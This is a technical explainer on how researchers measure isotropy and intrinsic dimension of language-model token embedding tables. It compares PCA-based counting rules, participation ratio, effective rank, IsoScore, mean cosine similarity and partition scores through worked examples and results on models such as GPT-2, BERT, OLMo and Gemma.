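# Anisotropy and intrinsic dimension of token embeddings as measures of how fully a model uses its embedding space

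## What is a token embedding table, and what would it mean to use all of it?

A token embedding table is the matrix of learned numbers that a language model uses to turn text into vectors. It has one row for each token in the model's vocabulary, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. With V tokens and d numbers in each row, the table is a V by d matrix, and V is usually dozens of times larger than d. Each row is a point in a space of d dimensions, so the table forms a cloud of V points. The cloud may spread in every direction or lie close to only a few. Researchers describe the cloud by its isotropy, which is how evenly the points spread over all directions, and its intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe them.

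### From text to the first layer

Before GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, processes the words "The cat sat", a fixed program called a tokenizer cuts the text into three tokens and replaces each with its number in the vocabulary (464, 3797 and 3332). The model then copies the three rows with those numbers from its table, without doing any arithmetic on them. The token for "cat" gets the same row in every sentence. *onóna* (2026), a paper on a new design for output tables, writes this lookup as e_j = E_{x_j}, meaning that the vector at position j is row x_j of the table E.

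GPT-2 adds a second learned vector that marks the token's position, and the sum enters the first layer. Each layer of a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, then adds information to the vector at each position, much of it from other positions in the text. The vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. The hidden states for "bank" can differ between "river bank" and "bank loan" because the words before it differ, even though both use the same row of the table.

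How much of a token's row remains after the first layer varies widely. Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026), in *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches*, tracked this in OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI with public checkpoints. In the one-billion-parameter version, after 10,000 training steps, the raw row made up essentially none of the power (the squared size) of the vector entering the second layer. Its share was 18% after 40,000 steps and 92% after 100,000. So even within one training run, the geometry of the table can be nearly the same as that of the earliest hidden states, or have little to do with it.

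The tables are large. According to the parameter count in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), the smallest GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, each with a row of 768 numbers. That makes 38.6 million numbers, nearly a third of the model's 124 million parameters. Gemma 4, Google DeepMind's open model family of 2026, has 262,144 rows according to *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026), and each row has 5,376 numbers in the 31-billion-parameter version. That makes 1.409 billion numbers, which agrees with the 1,410 million "embedder" parameters in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) and is less than 5% of the model's total.

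### Input tables, output tables and hidden states

A model also needs an output table. To predict the next token, it scores every token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of the last hidden state h with that token's row in the output table. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The output table also has V rows and d columns, so a designer can use one matrix for both tables, which is called tying. Press and Wolf recommended tying in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016), after experiments on recurrent networks, the architecture before transformers. On a standard English test set, tying cut their large model from 66 to 51 million parameters and lowered its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 78.4 to 74.3.

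GPT-2, BERT and Gemma tie their input and output tables, while Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 keep them separate. Alibaba's Qwen3 family ties them in models of up to 4 billion parameters and unties them from 8 billion. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) attributes this split to the larger share of parameters that a second table takes up in a small model.

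A tied table serves as both input and output table, but it is closer to an output table. Lopardo and colleagues compared a tied and an untied run of OLMo-1B by fitting the best linear map from one table to another and then taking the cosine between matching rows. The tied table scored 0.719 against the untied output table and 0.525 against the untied input table. The two runs used different versions of the training data, and there was only one run of each, but GPT-Neo and Pythia gave the same ordering. Lopardo and colleagues also trained a tied model and logged where its gradients came from. During the first 1,000 steps, about 70% of the gradient signal came from the output side. GPT-2's table is tied, so comparing it with an untied model's input table means comparing two different kinds of table.

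*Representational Capacity* (2026) found that a token's input and output rows are largely orthogonal in untied models. Some of that orthogonality comes from the choice of axes, since two separate tables need not share a coordinate system. In the untied OLMo-1B, Lopardo and colleagues found that the average cosine between rows rose from 0.012 for the raw tables to 0.440 after the best rotation and 0.574 after the best linear map.

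The literature calls all of these embeddings. In *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings*, Kataiwa, Hakaze and Ohki (2025) use the word for the rows of the input table, which they stress are parameters of the model. In *IsoScore*, Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) use "contextualized word embeddings" for hidden states, which exist only while the model processes a text. The difference also affects the statistics, because the rarest token counts as much as "the" among the table rows, while common words supply most of the hidden states collected from ordinary text.

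Hidden states also depend on which positions each token can draw on. In a causal model, such as GPT-2 or Gemma 4, the hidden state at a position can use only that position and earlier ones, because the model is trained to predict the next token and access to later tokens would reveal the answer. In a bidirectional model such as BERT, which Google published in 2018, every position can draw on the whole text, and the model is trained to fill in masked words. The lookup works the same way in both, so any difference between their embedding tables must come from training, through the gradients that reach the rows.

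### How a row gets its values

Before training, the table holds random numbers, usually drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and a small standard deviation. A configuration file for a Gemma 4 derivative on Hugging Face sets the standard deviation for new weights to 0.02, and Nakatsuka and Kubo report the same initial value for OLMo 2's input table. When d is 2,048, each row starts with a length of about 0.9 (0.02 times the square root of 2,048) and points in a random direction.

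Training changes these numbers by following the gradient, the rate at which the model's prediction error L changes as each number changes. Row k of an untied input table takes part in the computation only where token k occurs in the text. Its gradient is the sum of the gradients that arrive at those positions:

∂L/∂E_k = Σ ∂L/∂e_j, over all positions j where x_j = k.

If the token is absent from the batch, the sum is empty and the gradient is exactly zero. In the output table, by contrast, each position t contributes (p_t(k) − y_t(k)) h_t to the gradient of row k, where p_t(k) is the probability the model gives to token k, and y_t(k) is 1 if k is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. Softmax never returns a probability of exactly zero, so every output row gets at least a small gradient at every step. If the input and output tables are tied, each row gets both kinds of gradient.

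The embeddings of rare tokens in an untied input table therefore stay close to their random initial values for a long time. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, divided the thousand most frequent words into ten groups by frequency and tracked their embeddings across 153 checkpoints of Pythia-12B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. Only the hundred most common words lost all correlation with their random initial arrangement. The tens of thousands of other rows in the table get even fewer updates than these thousand words.

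If a token never occurs in training, its row can shrink almost to zero. Many training recipes include weight decay, which shrinks every parameter by a tiny fraction at each step, and a row with no gradient gets no other updates to offset this. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, looked for such rows in 291 open model repositories. They found rows with lengths below one millionth, belonging to tokens that real text can produce, in 67 of 190 untied models and in none of the 101 tied ones. In the model OLMoE-1B-7B, 250 rows had shrunk to almost the same length, about 3 × 10⁻¹². An untied table can thus contain well-trained rows, rows that are still mostly noise and rows that are almost zero, and a measure computed over the whole table averages over all of them.

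### A line, a disk and a ball

To describe the shape of a cloud of points, one starts from its mean μ, the average of all rows. The variance along a direction is the average squared distance from the mean in that direction. The covariance of two coordinates is the average product of their deviations from the mean, and it is positive when the two tend to rise together. A single d by d matrix holds all of these numbers:

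C = (1/V) Σ (e_i − μ)(e_i − μ)ᵀ, over all V rows e_i.

Rudman and colleagues illustrate the idea with a line, a disk and a ball in three-dimensional space. Suppose the line runs from −1 to 1 along the first axis, the disk and the ball have radius 1, and points fill each shape evenly. The variances along the three axes are 1/3, 0 and 0 for the line; 1/4, 1/4 and 0 for the disk; and 1/5, 1/5 and 1/5 for the ball. The line uses one dimension of the space, the disk uses two, and the ball uses all three.

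If the disk is tilted equally towards all three axes, each coordinate has a variance of 1/6. These variances alone would suggest that the cloud fills the space, because the flatness shows up only in the covariances. Principal component analysis (PCA) recovers the flatness by rotating the axes until no two coordinates correlate. The new axes, called principal components, are the eigenvectors of C, the directions that the matrix stretches without turning. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the cloud along its eigenvector. For the tilted disk, the eigenvalues are again 1/4, 1/4 and 0.

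A cloud is isotropic when all d eigenvalues of C are equal, which means C is a multiple of the identity matrix. The mean doesn't affect isotropy, so a ball far from the origin is as isotropic as one centred on it. Real clouds can lie very far from the origin. In GPT-2's hidden states on a set of Wikipedia articles, Rudman and colleagues found coordinates of the mean vector between −32.36 and 198.19. Such an offset strongly affects cosine similarity, which compares directions from the origin.

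In this linear sense, a table uses all of its space when it has variance in all d directions, and uses it evenly when those variances are equal. An untrained table nearly meets both conditions, because independent random draws give every coordinate the same variance. Full use of the space is therefore not evidence of learning unless it is compared with the score of a random table of the same size.

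### Two senses of intrinsic dimension

One kind of intrinsic dimension is the number of linear directions in which the points vary appreciably, found by counting the eigenvalues that are clearly above zero. Another is the dimension of the surface, possibly curved, on which the points lie. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021) use a ring to distinguish the two in their review of brain recordings, *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*. One angle is enough to locate any point on a ring, so its dimension as a curve is one, but a flat ring takes up two linear dimensions and a warped ring three or more. They call the linear count the "embedding dimension", a term unrelated to token embeddings.

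The two counts can differ by as much as the space allows. As a number t runs evenly from 0 to 2π, the point with coordinates cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, and so on up to cos 384t and sin 384t traces a closed curve in 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2's table. Every coordinate has variance 1/2 and no two are correlated, so the curve is perfectly isotropic, but t alone locates every point on it. If half of the coordinates depend in the same way on a second number s, the points form a two-dimensional curved surface that still spans all 768 flat directions.

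An embedding table is a finite set of points, which may be too sparse to show the sheet that the analyst assumes they lie on. If 50,257 points lie evenly along the curve, about 130 of them fall within each cycle of the fastest coordinate, and a point's nearest neighbours trace out the curve. If the same points are spread evenly over the sheet, there are about 224 along each side for 192 cycles, or just over one per cycle, and the nearest neighbours no longer follow the surface.

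Measurements on hidden states show a gap of this kind. In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) analysed the last token's hidden state for samples of 10,000 short texts in several causal models. They needed on the order of 1,000 principal components to capture 99% of the variance, but estimated a dimension of around 10 from distances between neighbouring points. Across the Pythia models, the number of components grew in proportion to the width, while the distance-based estimate hardly changed. It can therefore be fair to describe the same vectors as using most of the model's dimensions or about one percent of them, depending on the measure.

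### What the measurements are for

The most practical reason to measure a table is to find parameters the model could do without. Lopardo and colleagues found that the input and output tables together hold 73.4% of the parameters in Pythia-70M. If the rows of a table lie close to a flat subspace of r dimensions, one can replace the V by d matrix with the product of a V by r matrix and an r by d matrix, and store r(V + d) numbers instead of Vd. For GPT-2 with r = 256, that is 13.1 million numbers instead of 38.6 million.

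This saving is possible only when the table has low linear dimension. A table that lies on a curved surface needs a nonlinear function to reproduce it. *Leviathan* (2026) trained models using both approaches at a scale of 400 million parameters. The model with a factorised input table reached a loss of 2.807, slightly worse than an ordinary tied model at 2.784. The *Leviathan* design, which replaces the factorised table with a nonlinear, continuous construction, reached 2.724 with the same number of parameters as the factorised model.

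Kataiwa and colleagues propose using intrinsic dimension to guide the choice of rank in LoRA, an efficient fine-tuning method that adds a low-rank correction to a frozen matrix. From neighbour distances, they estimated the intrinsic dimension of Pythia-410M's embedding table at about 25. When they applied LoRA to that table, ranks below this value gave clearly worse results and ranks above it gave slightly better ones. They tested only one model on one small data set. Rank is also a count of linear directions, while their estimate is the dimension of a possibly curved surface, so the two numbers need not agree.

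Such measures might help developers choose a vocabulary size. A larger vocabulary packs text into fewer tokens but adds rows to the table. In *Solar Open Technical Report*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) consider the burden of those extra rows negligible for models above 100 billion parameters. Developers have chosen very different sizes, with the same report listing 32,768 tokens for Mistral Large 2 and 200,019 for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

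The leading directions of a table can also reveal what a model has learned. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) examined the output table of Gemma-2-2B and found many word pieces in old English spelling along its first direction, with the long s that printers dropped around 1800. The paper infers that Google trained the model on a large volume of digitised old books. That is plausible, but rare tokens with similar training histories might also line up this way even if the training data contained little such text.

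## How is a PCA-based intrinsic dimension computed?

Computing a PCA-based intrinsic dimension takes four steps: centring the rows of the embedding table, forming their covariance matrix, finding its eigenvalues, and reducing those eigenvalues to one number. The first three steps are standard, but there is no agreed rule for the fourth, and the choice of rule alone can change the result tenfold.

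### From rows to eigenvalues

A toy table of four tokens and two columns has rows (5, 7), (1, 3), (4, 4) and (2, 6). The mean row is (3, 5), and subtracting it leaves (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each column has a variance of 2.5, and the covariance between them is 1.5. The two-by-two covariance matrix has eigenvalues 4 and 1. The variance is 4 along the diagonal on which both coordinates rise together, and 1 along the other diagonal. The eigenvalues add up to 5, like the two column variances, because rotating the axes doesn't change the total variance.

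Many programs skip the covariance matrix and compute the singular values of the centred table instead. Each singular value equals √(Vλ), where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue, so the singular values here are 4 and 2. Some programs divide by V − 1 instead of V when computing variances. This doesn't change the dimension, because all the counting rules below depend only on the ratios between eigenvalues.

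PCA is practical even for a large vocabulary because the covariance matrix is d by d regardless of the number of tokens. For BERT, the matrix is 768 by 768, and an ordinary laptop can find its eigenvalues in seconds.

### Counting the eigenvalues

Suppose a table with four columns has eigenvalues 6, 2, 1 and 1.

One rule, from Fukunaga and Olsen's *An Algorithm for Finding Intrinsic Dimensionality of Data* (1971), counts the eigenvalues that exceed a fixed fraction of the largest. It is the default in scikit-dimension, an open-source Python package for estimating intrinsic dimension, and the documentation for *skdim.id.lPCA* gives the default fraction as 0.05. With a largest eigenvalue of 6, the cut-off is 0.3, so all four directions count. The fraction is a convention, and Verveer and Duin's *An Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimators* (1995) used cut-offs that depended on the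 number of points, up to a typical maximum of 0.1.

This rule's weakness is that the largest eigenvalue alone sets the cut-off. If that eigenvalue were 60 instead of 6, the cut-off would be 3 and the count would fall from four to one, even though the other three eigenvalues had not changed.

A second rule counts how many of the largest eigenvalues are needed to reach a set share of the total variance, usually 90, 95 or 99%. In the example, the running totals are 60, 80, 90 and 100%, so the dimension is three at the 90% cut-off and four at 95%. Del Giudice (2020) calls such cut-offs "simple and often arbitrary rules of thumb" in the statistics tutorial *Effective Dimensionality*. The highest possible result can also be below d. At the 90% cut-off it is 692 for a table with 768 columns, because even a perfectly isotropic table needs only that many components.

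The choice of software can also change the result. The PCA code from scikit-learn, as reproduced in diffprivlib, requires a share of variance greater than the one requested, so a request for 90% would return four components in the example where "at least 90%" returns three. scikit-dimension also has a share-of-variance rule, but its default of 0.05 means 5% of the variance, not 95%. With that default, the perfectly isotropic table would get a dimension of 39.

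The participation ratio needs no cut-off. It is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

PR = (Σ λ_k)² / Σ λ_k².

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly k. For eigenvalues of 6, 2, 1 and 1, it is 10² / 42, or about 2.4. Squaring gives large eigenvalues the most weight, so directions with little variance barely affect the ratio.

Effective rank also avoids a cut-off, but it gives weak directions much more influence. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed it in 2007 for signal processing, where they wanted a version of matrix rank that could vary continuously. They divide each singular value by the sum of all of them, which gives shares p_k that add up to 1, and take the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

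effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k log p_k).

The singular values in the example are proportional to 2.45, 1.41, 1 and 1, the square roots of the eigenvalues. Their shares of the total are 0.42, 0.24, 0.17 and 0.17, and the effective rank is about 3.7. The effective rank cannot exceed the ordinary rank, and equals it only when all the non-zero singular values are the same.

Papers that use an entropy measure need to specify which numbers it was computed from. The estimators in Del Giudice's tutorial start from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Applying the same exponential of entropy directly to 6, 2, 1 and 1 gives about 3.0.

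These rules differ little in four dimensions but a great deal at the width of a real model. The last column below is for an invented 768-dimensional embedding table in which 68 directions have a variance of 10 and the other 700 have a variance of 0.1. The 700 weak directions together hold 9% of the total variance.

| Rule | Eigenvalues 6, 2, 1, 1 | 68 strong and 700 weak directions |
|---|---|---|
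| Above 5% of the largest | 4 | 68 |
| 90% of variance | 3 | 68 |
| 95% of variance | 4 | 393 |
| 99% of variance | 4 | 693 |
| Participation ratio | 2.4 | 83 |
| Effective rank | 3.7 | 444 |

All six numbers in the last column are correct. A paper could report that this embedding table uses 9% of its width or 90% of it, and readers could not tell which description is fairer unless they knew whether the weak directions matter to the model.

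Real data sets show the same spread. Bac, Mirkes and colleagues (2021), in *scikit-dimension*, ran seven PCA-based rules and twelve nonlinear estimators on 521 data sets. The range of dimensions varied greatly between methods, especially among the PCA-based rules. Duplicating every column of the data leaves the shape of the cloud unchanged, but it changed the dimension that some rules gave. The Kaiser rule, which counts eigenvalues above the average, was among the most sensitive. In the example, the average of 6, 2, 1 and 1 is 2.5, so the rule counts one direction. Duplicating the columns gives 12, 4, 2, 2 and four zeros, which also average 2.5, so the rule counts two. The extra zeros do not affect the participation ratio, the effective rank or the threshold relative to the largest eigenvalue.

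### The ceiling at V − 1

A small vocabulary limits the dimension regardless of training. After centring, the rows add up to zero, so the last row is minus the sum of the others and adds no new direction. The covariance matrix therefore has at most V − 1 or d non-zero eigenvalues, whichever is smaller. Verveer and Duin state that N vectors span a space of N − 1 dimensions.

In most language models V is far larger than d, so the ceiling has no effect. It matters in music models, which often have only a few hundred tokens for pitches, durations and the like. In *Byte Pair Encoding for Symbolic Music*, Fradet, Gutowski and colleagues (2023) trained a GPT-2-type model on piano music with 149 tokens and rows of 512 numbers. At least 364 of that table's 512 eigenvalues must be zero, so no training method could have filled more than 148 dimensions. They measured a PCA dimension of 62, which is 12%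 of the width but 42% of the possible 148. They cite Fukunaga and Olsen for the method but give no threshold, so it's hard to say how strong the 62 directions are.

The ceiling also applies to samples. PCA on 512 rows drawn from a table of 30,000 will find at most 511 dimensions, even if the full table has more.

### What happens before the count

Centring can change the result more than the choice of rule does. Without it, the calculation counts the distance from the origin to the centre of the cloud as spread within the cloud. Suppose the mean of the example table lies along the strongest direction and has a squared length of 30. The uncentred calculation then gives 36, 2, 1 and 1 instead of 6, 2, 1 and 1. The participation ratio drops from 2.4 to 1.2, the effective rank from 3.7 to 2.9, and the count given by the 5% threshold from four to two.

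BERT's 994 unused placeholder tokens are an extreme case of this. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (Hadfield, 2026) examines them separately. Their rows have an average length of 1.161, and the mean of those rows has a length of 1.154. Subtracting the mean leaves an average length of only 0.125, so the rows are nearly the same vector plus a little noise. Hadfield's measure, which includes centring, gives the noise a dimension of 561. Without centring, the same formula would give about 13. BERT's other 29,528 rows have a smaller common part, with a mean of length 0.937 and an average row length of 1.410.

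Not all papers subtract the mean embedding first. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) compute the effective rank of an output table from its singular values, using a formula with no centring step, and divide it by the smaller of V and d. A low score may therefore mean that the rows vary in few directions or that they share a large mean. Rudman and colleagues require that a measure of isotropy not depend on the mean, and their IsoScore meets this requirement.

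Row length matters because a row's contribution to the covariance matrix grows with the square of its distance from the mean. Analysts who care only about direction can scale every row to length 1 first. In Hadfield's simulations with matrices of about a thousand rows, subtracting each row's average and then scaling the row to length 1 raised the dimension slightly, mostly where it was already low. Scaling is riskier in an untied table where weight decay has shrunk some rows to almost nothing, because dividing such a row by its length turns leftover rounding noise into a vector of length 1.

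Some analysts also scale each column to variance 1, which is equivalent to using the correlation matrix instead of the covariance matrix. This can erase the differences in variance that they want to measure. If the variances of 6, 2, 1 and 1 lie along the four columns, scaling makes all of them 1, and every rule except Kaiser's gives four dimensions. If the same cloud is rotated before scaling, the result will generally be lower. A model's coordinate axes are partly an accident of training, so a measure of the table's shape should not depend on them.

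The usual formula gives each token the same weight, 1/V. Weighting by frequency replaces this with the token's probability in text, q_i:

μ = Σ q_i e_i and C = Σ q_i (e_i − μ)(e_i − μ)ᵀ.

The weighted and unweighted versions emphasize quite different rows. If a token's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, as is roughly true of words, the 1,000 most common tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000 get about 66% of the weight, compared with 2% in the unweighted version. The unweighted version shows how all the rows fill the space, including those of rare tokens that have barely moved from their random starting values. The weighted version describes the embeddings that the first layer receives from typical text. Hadfield suggests that sampling tokens from real text might be more meaningful than sampling them from the vocabulary, but did not try it. It isn't obvious in advance which version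 will give the higher dimension, or by how much.

### Why curved surfaces get too high a count

PCA uses only straight axes, so it can count extra dimensions when the data lie on a curve or a bent surface, as with the ring that Jazayeri and Ostojic describe. The count depends on how much of the ring the data cover. On a quarter of the ring, the variance across the arc is about 4% of the variance along it, so the 5% threshold gives one dimension. On half of the ring, the ratio is 19%, and the threshold gives two. On the full ring, the two variances are equal.

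Fukunaga and Olsen designed their method to avoid this. They divided the data into many small regions, where a curved surface is nearly flat, and counted eigenvalues within each region. They reported that this usually gives a much lower dimension than PCA on the whole data set. scikit-dimension describes the input to its basic routine as a "local dataset", and the documentation for *pcaLocalDimEst* in the R package intrinsicDimension uses nearly the same words. Researchers who run the rule on an entire embedding table and cite the 1971 paper use its threshold but omit the division into regions, which dealt with curvature.

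Bac and colleagues note that a neighbourhood should be small enough to look flat but large compared with the noise, and that it should contain enough points. A token's neighbourhood in an embedding table may not meet all three conditions.

Del Giudice points out that an effective dimension, such as the participation ratio, can fall above or below the intrinsic dimension, so linear measures don't always overestimate it. A long, thin strip of paper is two-dimensional, but nearly all of its variance lies along its length, so its participation ratio is close to 1. Noise, in contrast, raises the participation ratio. Adding a variance of 1 in every direction turns variances of 6, 2, 1 and 1 into 7, 3, 2 and 2, and the participation ratio rises from 2.4 to 3.0 even though the table contains no more information.

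### The Patnaik-Pearson dimension

The measure Hadfield introduced in September 2026 has the same form as the participation ratio but uses the singular values s_k of the centred table in place of the eigenvalues:

PP = (Σ s_k)² / Σ s_k².

For eigenvalues of 6, 2, 1 and 1, this gives about 3.4, and for the invented table with 68 strong directions it gives 254. Taking square roots narrows the gap between strong and weak directions, so the result is never lower than the participation ratio. It is also never higher than the effective rank. Hadfield notes that "participation ratio" is one of the names already used for this formula, so a reader who sees that name has to check whether it was applied to eigenvalues or singular values.

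The derivation starts from an estimator based on the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. Hadfield applies it to a Gaussian cloud and simplifies the result using an approximation by Patnaik and Pearson. The argument has a gap, because the squared distance between two points in a Gaussian cloud is a sum of terms weighted by the variances, and putting variances into the Patnaik formula gives the ordinary participation ratio. Hadfield's definition instead uses singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations. The measure is still a reasonable summary of a spectrum, but the derivation gives no reason to prefer it to the older participation ratio.

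Hadfield measured the PCA-based intrinsic dimension of tokens as they passed through BERT. He repeatedly drew 512 tokens at random from the vocabulary and ran them through the model's 12 layers. The dimension fell steadily from about 380 in the embedding table to about 120 at the last layer. The number of points, and therefore the maximum possible dimension of 511, was the same at every layer, so the fall reflects a real change in the shape of the point cloud. However, the inputs were random tokens, and hidden states from ordinary sentences might behave differently.

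The starting value is less informative about BERT's table than it seems, because it depends on the sample size. It is 49% of the width but 74% of the maximum possible for 512 points. As Hadfield increased the sample from 100 tokens to 10,000, the average dimension rose from 11% of BERT's width to 85%. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a causal model with rows of 1,536 numbers, it rose from about 50% for 1,536 tokens to more than 90% for 20,000. Hadfield conjectures that it would approach the full 1,536 for the whole vocabulary. He sampled because he considered the complete tables too large to process, but the covariance matrix for the DeepSeek table is only 1,536 by 1,536, so this conjecture would be easy to check.

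The causal model also compressed its inputs, but in a different pattern across layers. For samples of 2,000 tokens, the dimension started at around 1,200, fell to about 200 in the early layers, stayed there until roughly layer 20 of 28, and then rose to around 500. These figures aren't directly comparable with BERT's because the samples were larger relative to the model's width. Within each model, though, the dimension of the embedding table differs from that of the hidden states computed from it by a factor of two or more, using the same measure and the same tokens.

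## How is IsoScore computed, and how do other isotropy measures differ?

IsoScore measures how evenly the variance of a cloud of vectors fills its space, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the participation ratio on a different scale, although the seven steps Rudman and colleagues use to define it look unrelated to the PCA-based dimensions. It therefore depends only on the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Mean cosine similarity and the partition score, which papers often report as isotropy, also depend on where the cloud lies relative to the origin, so they can disagree sharply with IsoScore about the same vectors.

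### From variances to a score

The IsoScore calculation starts by rotating a cloud of n-dimensional points onto its principal components and listing the eigenvalues, which are the variances along those components. For an embedding table, n equals d. The example with eigenvalues 6, 2, 1 and 1 has n = 4.

The next step rescales this list of variances so that its length (the square root of the sum of squares) equals √n. This is also the length of the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1), which represents a perfectly isotropic cloud. In the example, rescaling reduces the length from √42, or about 6.48, to 2, and the variances become 1.85, 0.62, 0.31 and 0.31.

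The distance between the rescaled variances and the all-ones vector, here 1.35, measures how far the cloud is from isotropy. This distance is largest when one direction holds all the variance, where it equals √(2(n − √n)), or 2 for n = 4. Dividing the distance by its maximum gives the "isotropy defect" δ, here 0.676.

Two more formulas turn the defect into a number of dimensions k and then into the score:

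k = (n − δ²(n − √n))² / n and IsoScore = (k − 1) / (n − 1).

The example gives k = 2.38 and an IsoScore of 0.46. Rudman and colleagues derived the formula for k by calculating δ for a cloud with equal variance in k directions and none in the others, then solving for k.

A few lines of algebra show that k is the participation ratio. Let v be the rescaled variances and S their sum. Since the squares of v add up to n,

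‖v − 1‖² = n − 2S + n = 2(n − S).

Dividing by the largest possible squared distance gives δ² = (n − S) / (n − √n). The expression n − δ²(n − √n) is therefore just S, and k = S²/n. The rescaling makes S equal to √n Σλ / √(Σλ²), so

k = (Σλ)² / Σλ² = PR, and IsoScore = (PR − 1) / (n − 1).

For the example, (100/42 − 1)/3 is again 0.46.

Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) write the score in this short form in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*. The identity also appears in the measurements Parupudi (2026) reports for 19 sentence-embedding models in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*. IsoScore and the participation ratio divided by n never differ by more than 0.002 for these models, so reporting both adds almost no information.

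The short form also makes PCA unnecessary, because the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, and their squares add up to the sum of the squares of all its entries. In the earlier toy table, each column has a variance of 2.5 and their covariance is 1.5. The participation ratio is therefore 5² / (2 × 2.5² + 2 × 1.5²) = 25/17, or 1.47, and the IsoScore is 0.47.

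### How to read the number

If a point cloud in n dimensions has equal variance in k directions and none in the rest, its IsoScore is (k − 1)/(n − 1). In nine dimensions, the score rises from 0 for one direction to 1 for all nine, and each added direction raises it by 0.125. Rudman and colleagues therefore suggest reading an IsoScore as roughly the fraction of dimensions that a cloud uses uniformly.

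They also prove that no cloud with only k non-zero variances can score higher than this. A small vocabulary therefore limits the IsoScore, as it does the PCA dimension. The piano-music model, with 149 tokens and 512 columns, could not score above 147/511, or about 0.29, however well it was trained.

Reading the score as a fraction of dimensions works less well when one direction has much more variance than the others. Suppose a 768-dimensional table has 10% of its variance in one direction and the other 90% spread evenly over the remaining 767. Its IsoScore is only 0.12, even though all but one of its directions have equal variance. If that one direction has half of the variance, the score falls to 0.004.

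Parupudi found that one coordinate held 41% of the variance in GPT-2's sentence embeddings, which were averages of its hidden states. Even if the other coordinates had shared the remaining 59% equally, the IsoScore would have been at most about 0.006. The measured score was 0.002. A score near zero can therefore mean either that almost all directions are unused or that one direction is much stronger than many others still in use. Only the full list of eigenvalues can distinguish these cases.

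IsoScore also doesn't measure which directions carry the variance, as Bernas and colleagues note. Two tables can have the same score and use entirely different parts of the space. The score doesn't determine the shape of the cloud either. A ball, a cube and the closed curve in 768 dimensions described earlier all score 1.

### Mean cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Researchers usually estimate the mean cosine similarity from randomly chosen pairs. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (Meyer and Buys, 2026) used 1,000 pairs of hidden states per layer. Rudman and colleagues used 250,000 and attributed differences between their results and earlier ones to sampling noise.

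Sampling is avoidable. If ū is the average of the V rows after each has been scaled to length 1, the exact mean over all pairs of different rows is

mean cosine = (V‖ū‖² − 1) / (V − 1).

For a large table this is practically ‖ū‖². GPT-2's table has about 1.26 billion pairs of rows, but the formula needs only one pass through the 50,257 rows. It also shows that the measure captures how strongly the rows share a common direction, but not how they vary around it.

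Suppose the points come from a round Gaussian cloud with variance 1 in every direction and mean μ. The dot product of two independent points averages ‖μ‖², and the squared length of a point averages ‖μ‖² + n. The mean cosine is therefore about

‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + n).

If the cloud is centred on the origin, this is 0, and if every coordinate has a mean of 3, it is 9/10. The IsoScore is 1 in both cases, because moving the cloud does not change its covariance matrix.

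Mean cosine similarity can also make a highly anisotropic cloud look isotropic. If the points lie along a single line through the origin, evenly on both sides, about half of the pairs have a cosine of 1 and half have −1. The mean is then about 0, which many papers read as perfect isotropy. The IsoScore is also 0, but on its scale that is the value for the least isotropic cloud possible.

BERT's unused placeholder tokens closely resemble the shifted round cloud. From Hadfield's figures, their mean cosine must be about 0.99. Among Parupudi's sentence embeddings, E5-large is less isotropic than Mistral-7B by mean cosine (0.696 versus 0.466) but more isotropic by IsoScore (0.118 versus 0.004).

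### The partition score

The partition score compares different directions using an exponential sum. For a direction c, given as a vector of length 1,

Z(c) = Σ exp(c · x), over all points x,

and the score is the smallest value of Z(c) divided by the largest. If Z is the same in every direction, the score is 1. Since nobody can check every direction, programs usually try only the eigenvectors of XᵀX, where the matrix X holds the points as rows. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SemPA*, a paper on sentence embeddings, still use this version under the name "isotropy score".

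The table below gives all three measures for a round cloud of points in ten dimensions with variance 1 in every direction. The values are for a very large sample, and the cosine values are approximate.

| Mean of each coordinate | IsoScore | Mean cosine | Partition score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.00008 |

The partition score falls even faster than the cosine rises, because it depends exponentially on the mean. The eigenvector shortcut understates this fall. In the second row, Z is smallest in the direction opposite the mean, but the shortcut evaluates Z in only one direction along each axis. Checking all directions would give a score of about 0.002 instead of 0.04.

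Even for a centred cloud, the score depends on the scale of the coordinates. If the points are Gaussian, the score is exp(−(λ_max − λ_min)/2), where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. For eigenvalues of 6, 2, 1 and 1, this gives 0.08. Dividing every coordinate by ten leaves the cloud's shape unchanged but divides the eigenvalues by a hundred, which raises the score to 0.98.

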